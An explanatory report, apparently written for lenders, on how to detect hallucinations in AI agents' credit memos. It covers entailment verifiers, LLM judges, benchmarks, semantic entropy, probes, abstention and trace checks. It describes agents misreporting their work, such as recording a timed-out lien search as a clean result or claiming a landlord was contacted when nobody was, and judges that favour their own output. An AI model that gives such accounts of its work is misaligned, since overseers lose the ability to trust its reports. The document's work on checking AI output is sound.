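An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and returns a score. Some models return three probabilities, one each for entailment, contradiction and neither, which match the verdicts supported, contradicted and unverifiable. Others return only the probability that the passage supports the claim. Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *FISCAL*, built a model of this kind by training MiniCheck-7B, a small general-purpose verifier, on synthetic financial claims. The model reads a document *d* and a claim *c* and answers with one word, yes or no. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes":

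*C* = P(yes | *c*, *d*)

A program then accepts the claim if *C* reaches a threshold *τ* and flags it otherwise.

Suppose the bakery's file contains the sentence "The hotel group accounted for 38% of 2025 sales." A model might score the memo's customer claim at 0.03 against that sentence (the scores here are invented), and any reasonable threshold would flag the claim. A vaguer sentence, such as "Most of our customers are cafés that each buy under 5% of our output", is harder to judge. It doesn't support the claim, because "most" allows for one large buyer, but the two sound alike, so the score might be 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the claim and one of 0.7 would flag it. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct claims.

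A single score also doesn't distinguish a contradicted claim from an unverifiable one. The customer claim and the claim "there are no tax liens" would both score low, although the first needs a correction and the second needs a lien search.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives a prompt, the evidence and the claim, and returns a verdict with reasons. For the customer claim, the prompt might tell the model to use only the attached page, choose one of the three verdicts, and quote the sentence that justifies its choice. A good response would be "contradicted", followed by the sentence about the hotel group and a note that 38% is more than 10%, so that a credit officer can quickly confirm the verdict.

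| | Entailment model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score | A verdict with written reasons |
| Cost | Low; runs on the lender's own computers | Higher; a fee per call or large servers |
| Speed | Fast; one score per claim | Slower; the model has to write its answer |
| Repeatability | Nearly the same score every time | Verdicts can vary between runs |
| Record for an auditor | Score, threshold and model version | Reasons and quoted evidence |

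Small entailment models need much less hardware than large LLM judges. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran an entailment model and several other small detectors on an Apple M4 Pro, a personal-computer chip, while their main LLM judge, with 235 billion parameters, needed a server. A small model also lets a bank keep borrowers' tax returns on its own machines.

LLM judges vary between runs because they generate text partly at random. A lender can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Verdicts can still change if a vendor updates a hosted model, so the lender should store the model version, prompt and evidence with each verdict.

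Written reasons make a judge's verdict easier to review, but they are also generated text and may sound plausible without reflecting what produced the verdict. The judge's quotation from the file is more useful because the reviewer can check it against the original. Small models can also give reasons. *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents a one-billion-parameter verifier that writes a short explanation before its verdict.

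### How accurate current verifiers are

Developers usually compare verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by source documents. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing would score 50%.

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models held the top five places on the public leaderboard in mid-November. The table combines the leaderboard's scores with those reported in *GauntletScore* and *ThinknCheck*.

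| Verifier | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, a panel of three models | Not given | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not given | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Not given | 78.5% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
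| GPT-4o | Not given | 75.9% |

The best score has risen by only about two points since MiniCheck came out in 2024. The leading systems are effectively tied, since the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore alone is about two points wide. Scores vary much more between datasets than between systems, from around 60% on one set of expert questions to around 90% on another set, so the average does not reliably predict how any of these systems would do on credit memos.

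Balanced accuracy near 78% leaves a lot of errors. The two decision models in the GauntletScore panel each accepted about 89% of supported claims and flagged about 67% of unsupported ones. In a memo with 100 claims, 5 of them unsupported, either model would on average flag three or four of the unsupported claims and about ten of the supported ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms.

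Larger models have at most a modest lead on this task. In *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 85.9% across six sets of claims, and the smaller MiniCheck averaged 81.4%. These scores are F1 averaged over the supported and unsupported classes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a plain LLM judge was competitive with specialised detectors and that all of them had ample room to improve.

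The bigger risk with a small verifier is that it may do badly on unfamiliar text. MiniCheck-7B scored 50%, no better than guessing, on a set of scientific claims used in *ThinknCheck*. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system that checks the premises of comments in peer reviews, normally uses Jev as its verifier. Replacing Jev with MiniCheck-7B cut the system's score from 63.0 to 54.0, where 50 is chance.

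Training a checking model on financial text helps, mostly by reducing false alarms. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the published figures imply that the original MiniCheck-7B rejected 42% of supported financial claims, while their retrained version rejected 15%. The share of unsupported claims caught rose only from 85% to 88%. GPT-4o rejected fewer than 2% of supported claims but caught only about 80% of unsupported ones. These percentages assume that "recall" in the paper means the share of supported claims accepted, as its formulas suggest. Elsewhere, recall usually means the share of errors caught, so anyone comparing vendors should ask which class a recall figure describes.

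The retrained model had an advantage in that test because the same software generated its training and test claims. On two outside sets of financial claims, its accuracy was 75.6% and 62.6%, compared with 69.2% and 58.6% for the original model.

### Long filings

A verifier also has to find the relevant sentence in the text it receives. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions about SEC filings, each paired with a correct and a hallucinated answer. The benchmark starts with chunks of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and adds real filing text around each chunk to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

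Detection got worse as the contexts grew. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) substantially improved a seven-billion-parameter model. *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a blog post about the benchmark (Thrift, 2026), reports that on the short chunks an untuned model of that size did only slightly better than guessing, while a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering reached an F1 of 0.882, higher than any closed model tested. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.916, but this may be inflated because the same model wrote the benchmark's answers.

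In *LongNovel* (2026), a test on summaries of novels, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at detecting hallucinations fell from 75.5% with 16,000 tokens of context to 67.0% with 100,000. Small models can fail at much shorter lengths. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) extended a small encoder, the type of model behind many entailment checkers, to accept longer documents. After standard training, the encoder's accuracy dropped sharply once the relevant text was more than 1,000 tokens away. A modified training method raised that limit to about 2,000 tokens, but both versions performed poorly beyond 4,000. A model's advertised context length therefore doesn't prove that it can use all of that text.

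The verifier's task is easier if a search of the loan file first narrows its reading to a page or two. But even a perfect verifier cannot confirm or refute a claim if the search missed the relevant evidence.

Another flaw in PHANTOM is that a detector could often identify hallucinated answers by their length alone. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of its answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones had 55 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer over 55 words would therefore be right about 75% of the time without using the filings.

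A model fine-tuned on PHANTOM could learn this length cue, and some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from it. The cue would be useless on a credit memo, where a claim like "there are no tax liens" is only five words long whether it is true or false. Lenders that build their own tests should match the lengths of correct and incorrect claims, or at least check how well word count alone can tell them apart.

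### Which errors detectors miss

A detector's overall accuracy does not show which kinds of error it misses. Chen and colleagues had a language model write nine kinds of hallucinated answer to 454 PHANTOM questions, and a separate pass confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,086 answers were hallucinations. An LLM-based detector correctly judged whether an answer was hallucinated in 80.2% of cases, but it named the right kind of error for only 44.7% of the hallucinations. An accuracy of 80.2% is also poor on this set, because flagging every answer would have scored 89%.

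| Kind of error | Share of hallucinations missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 6.8% |
| Temporal | 11.1% |
| Entity | 17.6% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Instruction drift | 28.5% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| PHANTOM-style | 46.8% |

The detector did best on wrong numbers and invented rules, which a lender can also catch by recalculating or looking up the policy. It did much worse on faulty reasoning, for which the lender has few other automatic checks. A memo makes this kind of error if it infers from two good years that "the bakery can absorb the loss of any one customer", even if all its figures are correct.

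Surprisingly, the detector missed more of the answers that differed most from the correct one. It caught a single changed number more often than a complete rewrite. Its miss rate did not increase with longer contexts, staying between 19% and 24%. False alarms, which a miss rate doesn't count, could still have increased with length, and that might explain the apparent conflict with PHANTOM's main result.

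The detector scored low on naming errors partly because it never correctly used two of the nine labels, "instruction drift" and "reasoning hallucination". The likely reason is that its prompt did not offer them. Those two kinds made up 23% of the hallucinations, so the detector could not have scored above 77%.

Chen and colleagues then wrote a two-stage prompt that asks the model to decide whether the answer is hallucinated and, only if so, to choose among eight kinds of error. Accuracy rose to 95.6% for the yes-or-no decision and 56.1% for the kind of error. But the prompt lets the model compare the answer with the question, the source text and the correct answer. A bank has no correct answer for a live memo, so the 95.6% is weak evidence of how well the prompt would catch errors in daily use. The prompt is useful for grading an agent before launch, when the bank can prepare the correct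 answers. The researchers also developed the prompt from a diagnosis of the same examples they used to test it.

Neither detector has a reported false alarm rate. The two-stage version made about 180 mistakes, and about 430 of the examples were not hallucinations. Its false alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 42%, depending on how many of those mistakes were false alarms. That range is too wide to use for planning a reviewer's workload.

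In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms. They generated conversations about Korean financial documents and introduced five kinds of error into half of the 808 test answers. GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the altered answers and wrongly flagged 44 of the 404 faithful ones (10.9%). When the models also had to name the kind of error, GPT-5's average F1 across the five kinds was 0.72, and GPT-4o's was 0.29. A common mistake was to confuse contradicted answers with unverifiable ones.

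Most of GPT-5's false alarms involved responses that rightly declined to answer. In a version of the test with separate labels for justified and unjustified refusals, it correctly labelled only 35% of the justified ones. Such a judge would penalise a careful agent for writing "the file contains no lien search", much as most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to decide whether the documents could answer the question before judging the answer. It reached 89.6% accuracy on the version with refusal labels, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. Training on the labels alone gave 82.2%, so the intermediate step helped. The same approach could suit credit memos, where a model would look for evidence about liens before judging the sentence about them.

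Real errors may be distributed quite differently from planted ones. Cho and colleagues also examined a field test of a live financial chatbot, in which human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as containing errors. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 hallucinations, which implies a rate of about 22% across all responses. Only 22 of the 224 were wrong numbers, while 73 were invented details and 65 were answers to questions that the documents could not settle. A lender that tested its detector only on altered figures would learn little about how well it catches invented details or unsupported answers.

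### Misleading data in the evidence

Judges can also fail because their evidence is bad. Many systems extract facts from documents into short structured records, such as "Procter & Gamble, growth guidance, 4%, 2024", to make searching easier. Kumar and colleagues tested how adding such records to the original text affects a detector. They used 755 questions and answers about the annual reports of 57 large US companies. Software had extracted the records, and nobody had corrected them.

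The researchers scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels. The records lowered every detector's score.

| Detector | MCC, text only | MCC, text and records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Vectara's trained classifier | 0.435 | 0.242 |
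| LettuceDetect, which marks suspect phrases | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| Text similarity, using Qwen | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Entailment model | 0.177 | 0.117 |

The extra records helped the Qwen judge correct 20 verdicts but led it to get 93 others wrong. The most common cause of these new errors was a record with the wrong period. According to Kumar and colleagues, the LLM judges favoured the structured records even where the prose contradicted them. The similarity method's performance fell only slightly, although it had been much weaker than the judges on clean text.

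Most of this damage would not have shown up in F1, which fell only from 0.863 to 0.818 for the Qwen judge. The researchers calculated F1 for the correct answers, which made up 68% of the set, so a program that accepted every answer would have scored about 0.81.

Banks create the same conditions when they spread a borrower's accounts into a standard layout. Suppose the software misreads the hotel group's share as 3.8% and an LLM judge receives both the spreadsheet and the original page. The judge may follow the spreadsheet and accept the claim that no customer's share exceeds 10%. The bank can avoid this by giving the judge only the original page and checking the spreadsheet separately.

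### Biases and shared errors

An LLM judge may prefer text that it wrote. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). That finding concerns the quality of whole pieces of work, and a judge that checks one claim against one passage has less room for such a preference. The risk is greater when a model chooses between its own draft memo and a bank analyst's. Removing the names from the drafts may not prevent this, because the model may still favour its own style.

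Judges and verifiers are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the claim. *ThinknCheck* reports that asking its untrained base model to reason step by step lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%. When Sharma and colleagues trained their verifier without paraphrased claims, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 85% to 53%. *ThinknCheck* describes the opposite error in a model trained by another method, which tended to accept any claim that reused the document's phrases. Such a model might accept "No customer exceeds 10% of revenue" if the file contained "one customer exceeds 10% of revenue".

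A lender can test for this by rewording claims without changing their meaning and counting how many verdicts change. It should also make small edits that reverse the meaning, such as deleting "no", and count how many verdicts stay the same.

Errors are harder to catch when the agent and the judge make the same mistake. If both use the same model and it misreads a blurred "38%" as "3.8%", the judge will confirm the agent's error. Asking that model several times does not help if it misreads the page every time. Using a judge from a different developer should reduce these shared errors, though there is little direct evidence of how much.

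The results from Cho and colleagues show no sign that judges are worse at catching errors from their own developer's models. GPT-5 caught an average of 85% of the errors written by GPT-4o and 70% of those written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 85% and 71%. Flash's errors were harder for both judges to catch. But the researchers had told the models to write these errors, so the test cannot show whether a judge would catch an unintentional misreading that it would also make itself.

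### Panels of judges

A bank can also put each claim to several models and combine their verdicts. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose two verifiers make their mistakes independently and, like the decision models in the GauntletScore panel, each catch 67% of errors and wrongly flag 11% of correct claims.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
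| One verifier alone | 67% | 11% |
| Flag if either verifier objects | 89% | 21% |
| Flag only if both object | 45% | 1% |

Real verifiers make some of the same mistakes, so the changes in both columns would be smaller. For most credit memos, it seems better to flag a claim if either verifier rejects it, because a missed error can affect a loan, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

Hobbs and Hinson, who work for the company that makes GauntletScore, chose a rule closer to requiring agreement. Their system sends each claim to two decision models. Unless both find the claim supported with high confidence, it also goes to a general-purpose model. The system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. On 2,992 claims, the system wrongly rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer of the supported claims than the general-purpose model alone, but it also caught 2.0 points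 fewer of the unsupported ones. The difference in balanced accuracy was not statistically significant.

The panel was more useful for finding claims that need no further checking. When both decision models classified a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. But only 20% of claims met that condition, so the more expensive model still had to check the rest.

Panels of small models can also save money. Hobbs and Hinson cite a 2026 study by Onofri and Di Pietro in which a panel of ten small open models came within about 2.9 points of a leading LLM judge's balanced accuracy, at about 1/64 of the price.

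### Calibration on human labels

Whichever tool a lender chooses, it needs to measure the tool's errors on its own documents. Credit officers would label a sample of claims from past memos. The lender would run the tool on some of these claims, choose the threshold that gives an acceptable balance of missed errors and false alarms, and then confirm the result on the rest.

The sample has to contain enough errors to measure the verifier's recall, and errors are rare in good memos. If 2% of claims are wrong, 500 labelled claims will contain only about 10 errors. Even if the verifier catches 40 of 50 errors, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. A lender can plant more errors in memos that its staff have verified. It could copy the methods of the software used by Sharma and colleagues, which alters a value in the document, moves a figure to the wrong year or company, or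 deletes the evidence for a claim.

Planted errors are suitable for estimating recall, but a sample full of them distorts estimates of everyday precision. They can also distort training. *Fast and Faithful* found that datasets in which 89% to 100% of answers were hallucinated made its detector too quick to flag correct text. Incorrect labels also reduce detectors' performance, according to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Having two officers label some of the same claims would show how often they disagree, and a verifier cannot be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

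With a measured recall *r* and false alarm rate *a*, a lender can also estimate how many claims are really wrong. If *h* is the true hallucination rate, the share of claims that the verifier flags is

*q* = *rh* + *a*(1 − *h*)

and therefore

*h* = (*q* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

Suppose a verifier with a recall of 67% and a false alarm rate of 11% flags 14% of the claims in a month's memos. The estimated hallucination rate is (0.14 − 0.11) / (0.67 − 0.11), or about 5%. The estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were actually 13%, the estimate would fall to about 2%.

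## Detecting likely errors without a source document

Entailment models and LLM judges need a source passage, and some claims in a credit memo have none. The bakery's file may contain nothing to show whether "local demand for bread is stable", and a search may miss the page a figure came from. A lender can still look for signs that a claim was a guess by comparing repeated answers, measuring how much they vary, or examining the model's internal activations.

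These methods only estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, so a claim that passes is still unverifiable.

### Agreement across repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that when a model answers the same prompt several times, facts it has learned well will recur, while invented details will vary. The program generates more answers to the same prompt and asks an LLM whether each one supports the sentence being tested. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a higher score means the sentence is more likely to be invented. If only 3 of 20 reruns supported "no customer exceeds 10% of revenue", the sentence would score 0.85.

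The researchers tried this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Averaged over all levels of recall, SelfCheckGPT's precision was 93.4%, compared with 73.0% for random flagging and 87.5% for the best score based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. With four reruns, SelfCheckGPT ranked whole passages almost as well as with 20. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when it compared the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the reruns, so a source document is the better check when one exists.

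A later method, *FactSelfCheck* (2025), scores single facts instead of sentences, which suits memos that pack several figures into one sentence.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers is harder when the wording changes. "1.30" and "cash covers debt payments 1.3 times" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore put two answers in one group if each entails the other. They then calculate the entropy over the groups:

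*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a lender asks an agent ten times for the bakery's debt service coverage.

| Answer | Runs | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1.45 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1.20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total (*H*) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Entropy is 0 when all ten runs agree and 2.30 when they all differ. The score of 0.80 applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't show which answer is right. The disagreement may not come from guessing. The run that gave 1.20 may have deducted the owner's drawings, in which case the problem is an undefined term.

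Counting runs in this way gives the discrete version of semantic entropy. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its words. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.69. The questions covered trivia, science and simple arithmetic. They withheld the supporting passages because models that had them made too few errors to study. An agent drafting a memo has the loan file, so it may make different kinds of errors.

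Results on newer models are mixed. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports tests with GPT-5.4, scored on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The best agreement-based measure scored 0.75 when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, but 0.39 when other sources were added. The model's stated confidence fell less, from 0.63 to 0.54. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that agreement lagged behind stated confidence. Combining the two over two runs worked better than using either alone over many runs, and would also be cheaper for a lender.

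### Probes

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from them, using answers already marked right or wrong. In its simplest form, it calculates

*P*(error) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost.

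Probes can flag likely errors while the model is still writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly modified the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The training labels came from another LLM with web search, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

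The best evidence on financial text comes from *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026). Three models with eight or nine billion parameters each answered about 6,100 FinQA questions, with the relevant filing excerpt in the prompt. Probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for asking each model whether its own answer was true. The probe scores somewhat overstate how well the probes detect errors, because a probe on a model with random weights still reached 0.63 from surface features of the text.

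Rerunning each question eight times and counting how often the answers agreed scored between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model. This method scored higher than the probe for Llama-3.1-8B and lower for the other two models.

A probe may fail on a new kind of question. FinQA and TAT-QA are both sets of questions about company reports, but when Wang trained probes on one and tested them on the other, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random performance outside the training data. Obeso and colleagues had more success moving probes from long answers to short ones, and even between models. A lender should still assume that it needs labelled examples from its own memos, and new ones whenever the task changes.

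### What a bank can use with a vendor's model

| Method | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, discrete semantic entropy | The text of several answers |
| Standard semantic entropy | Several answers and their token probabilities |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | One answer and its token probabilities |
| Probe | Internal activations |

A bank that reaches a model through a vendor's interface always gets the text, sometimes gets token probabilities, and usually gets no activations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, for example, provide neither probabilities nor activations, according to *Why Don't You Know?*

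One run may be enough to detect likely errors when the model's token probabilities are available. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) presents the Calibrated Entropy Score, developed at JPMorganChase. The score measures the model's uncertainty at each token, then compares the answer's average and highest uncertainty with values typical of correct answers. On eight general question sets and ten models, including GPT-4.1, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several runs.

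A bank can also run the vendor's text through an open model that it hosts itself. Using this second model's word probabilities to detect errors worked poorly in the SelfCheckGPT experiments. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these probabilities measure the second model's uncertainty about the text, not that of the model that wrote it. Training a probe on the second model is more promising. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes one that uses an "observer" model's activations to judge whether an answer is faithful to a passage.

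### Errors that repeat

Agreement and entropy measure instability, so they miss consistent errors, a limitation Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. If the agent counted the same $36,000 of cash twice every time, all ten runs would give the bakery's coverage as 1.45, and the entropy would be 0 although the answer is wrong. Similarly, an agent that always writes "there are no tax liens" will show full agreement even if it has no information about liens.

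*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that recurred in all 15 reruns from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for the repeated errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, roughly the same as guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors.

Repeated errors are common on financial questions too. In Wang's test, when all eight reruns agreed on an answer, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time. Based on the test's counts, these unanimous errors made up 62% of all errors for Qwen3-8B, 44% for Gemma-2-9B and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across all the unanimous answers, the probes still had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best signal from the models' output. The probes' advantage was largest for wrong signs and for calculations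 that used the right inputs but reached the wrong result. A lender can catch many of these errors by redoing the calculation.

One false claim can also make the next harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long answers from Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series. If an agent invented a second shop for the bakery and then a rent for it, the rent might vary less between runs than the shop did.

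A second model can expose some errors that the first model repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in Tan and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions. Adding a probe on a second model also improved detection. However, the test used trivia and science questions, and two models given the same misprinted page may well make the same mistake.

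The strongest models of late 2026 still make both kinds of error, those that recur on every run and those that appear only on some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all four variants right four times each. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

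GPT-6.2 Astra, the best-performing model, repeated almost all its errors on every try. The published scores imply that it failed about 2.1% of questions on all four tries and gave mixed results on only 0.4%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, the figures were 16% and 31%. Rerunning a question may therefore reveal a smaller share of errors as models improve.

These scores are not estimates of error rates on loan files, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The kind of error matters more to a lender, because about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images and small borrowers often send scans.

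### Abstention

An agent abstains when it withholds an answer or refers it to a person because its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Researchers call the share of questions it answers "coverage", but "answer rate" avoids confusion with debt service coverage. A stricter threshold usually lowers both the answer rate and the share of answers that are wrong.

Wang's counts show what would happen if each model answered a FinQA question only when all its reruns agreed.

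| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Answer rate if it needs full agreement | Wrong among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 72% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 36% | 15% |

Llama's error rate falls the most, but nearly two thirds of its answers would be withheld, including about half of the correct ones. None of the three error rates would be acceptable in a credit memo.

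A better uncertainty score can reduce errors among the answers a system keeps. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) combined semantic entropy with a measure of how much the evidence raised the probability of an answer. The test used 200 answers to questions about company filings and earnings calls, half of them deliberately altered. Among the 30% of answers with the lowest risk scores, 3.3% were wrong, compared with 43.3% when answers were ranked by entropy alone. When 90% of answers were kept, 44.4% of them were wrong even with the combined score. Entropy may have done badly because of the test's design, since the original and altered versions of an answer would have identical entropy if they shared the same ten reruns. The method also needs real token probabilities. With estimated ones for Claude 3 Haiku, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

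Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the error rate has a mathematical guarantee. In one common version, a lender collects *n* past answers, marks each right or wrong, and records its uncertainty score. It then picks the loosest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *k* is the number of wrong answers that the threshold would let through and *α* is the highest error rate the lender will accept. With 499 past answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong ones. The chance that the next answer is both given and wrong is then at most 5%.

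That limit is a share of all questions, including those the agent declines. If the agent answers only half of the questions, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average, so errors could be rarer for loans to dentists and more common for loans to restaurants.

The conformal guarantee holds only if past and future answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new model version, a new loan product or a recession could break that assumption, as could treating many claims from one memo as separate cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly sets its thresholds on held-out data but claims no conformal guarantee, for example when the data shift. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) offers a method that keeps learning from partial feedback, even if the feedback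 is adversarial. A lender would still need a steady supply of checked answers.

A guarantee cannot make up for a poor uncertainty score. In Wang's test, 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers were unanimous but wrong. If agreement were the only score, the model could meet a 5% limit on wrong answers only by withholding every answer.

An agent can sometimes give a less specific answer instead of none. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* describes a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto that replaces a claim with vaguer versions until one meets the guarantee. In the bakery example, only seven of the ten runs give a coverage ratio of 1.30, but nine give one above the policy minimum of 1.25. The agent could report that coverage meets the minimum and leave the exact ratio to a credit officer.

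## Finding errors in an agent's intermediate steps

The bakery memo's sentence "there are no tax liens" reads the same whether the agent searched a lien register and found nothing, searched under the wrong name, or never searched at all. To tell these apart, a lender needs the trace, which is the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls and tool results. Suppose the bakery's trace looks like this:

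| Step | What the agent did | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the application | The bakery's legal name and the loan amount |
| 2 | Read the accounts | Revenue of $2.2 million and $2.4 million |
| 3 | Searched the lien register | "Request timed out", with no records |
| 4 | Wrote working notes | "Liens: none found" |
| 5 | Drafted the memo | "There are no tax liens" |

The mistake is in step 4. The register returned no records because the search never finished, but the agent recorded this as a clean result. In step 5, the agent copied the notes accurately.

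A check of the memo against the loan file would mark the sentence unverifiable. That verdict is correct, but the reviewer wouldn't learn from it that somebody needs to run the search again. If the agent saves its notes to the loan file, a checker may also find "Liens: none found" there and wrongly mark the claim supported. Lenders should therefore keep an agent's own notes out of the reference sources.

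Other mistakes can be just as hard to see in the finished memo. The agent might pull the debts of another bakery with a similar name, or read a figure in thousands as dollars. It might write "we confirmed the lease with the landlord" when it contacted nobody, or fail to mention that a tax return was missing.

### Comparing the memo with the trace

A program can do much of this comparison by matching each stated action to a tool call, each figure to a value a tool returned, and each citation to a page the agent retrieved.

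| Statement in the memo | What the trace should contain |
|---|---|
| "We searched for tax liens" | A completed search under the bakery's legal name |
| "Cash available for debt is $312,000" | That value, returned from the bakery's own accounts |
| "The policy minimum is 1.25 (credit policy, page 12)" | A retrieval of page 12 before the agent wrote the sentence |

The lien search appears in the bakery's trace, but the program also has to check whether the call succeeded and which borrower, register and dates it covered. For each figure, the program has to check the query that produced it. The trace stores the two together, which helps expose the "right number, wrong account" errors that Zhu and colleagues described. If no tool returned the figure, the program should look for a calculation that produced it and redo that calculation.

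If an agent cites a page it never opened, the page may still support the claim, but the agent can't have relied on it, and the citation may be a guess that happened to be right.

For these checks to work, the software that runs the tools should write the log, because an agent's description of its own work is also generated text and needs checking like the rest of its output.

### Fixed rules between steps

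Fixed rules can stop a bad result before it reaches the memo, where it may affect several paragraphs. Before a tool runs, a program can confirm that the tax number in the query matches the one on the application. After the tool runs, the program can check that the call succeeded, that the units are as expected, and that assets equal liabilities plus equity.

For the lien search, the bank could require a status field with four possible values: clear, liens found, failed, and not run. The search software would set the field, and the memo could include "no tax liens" only if the value was "clear". The software would then record the timeout as "failed", whatever the agent wrote in its notes.

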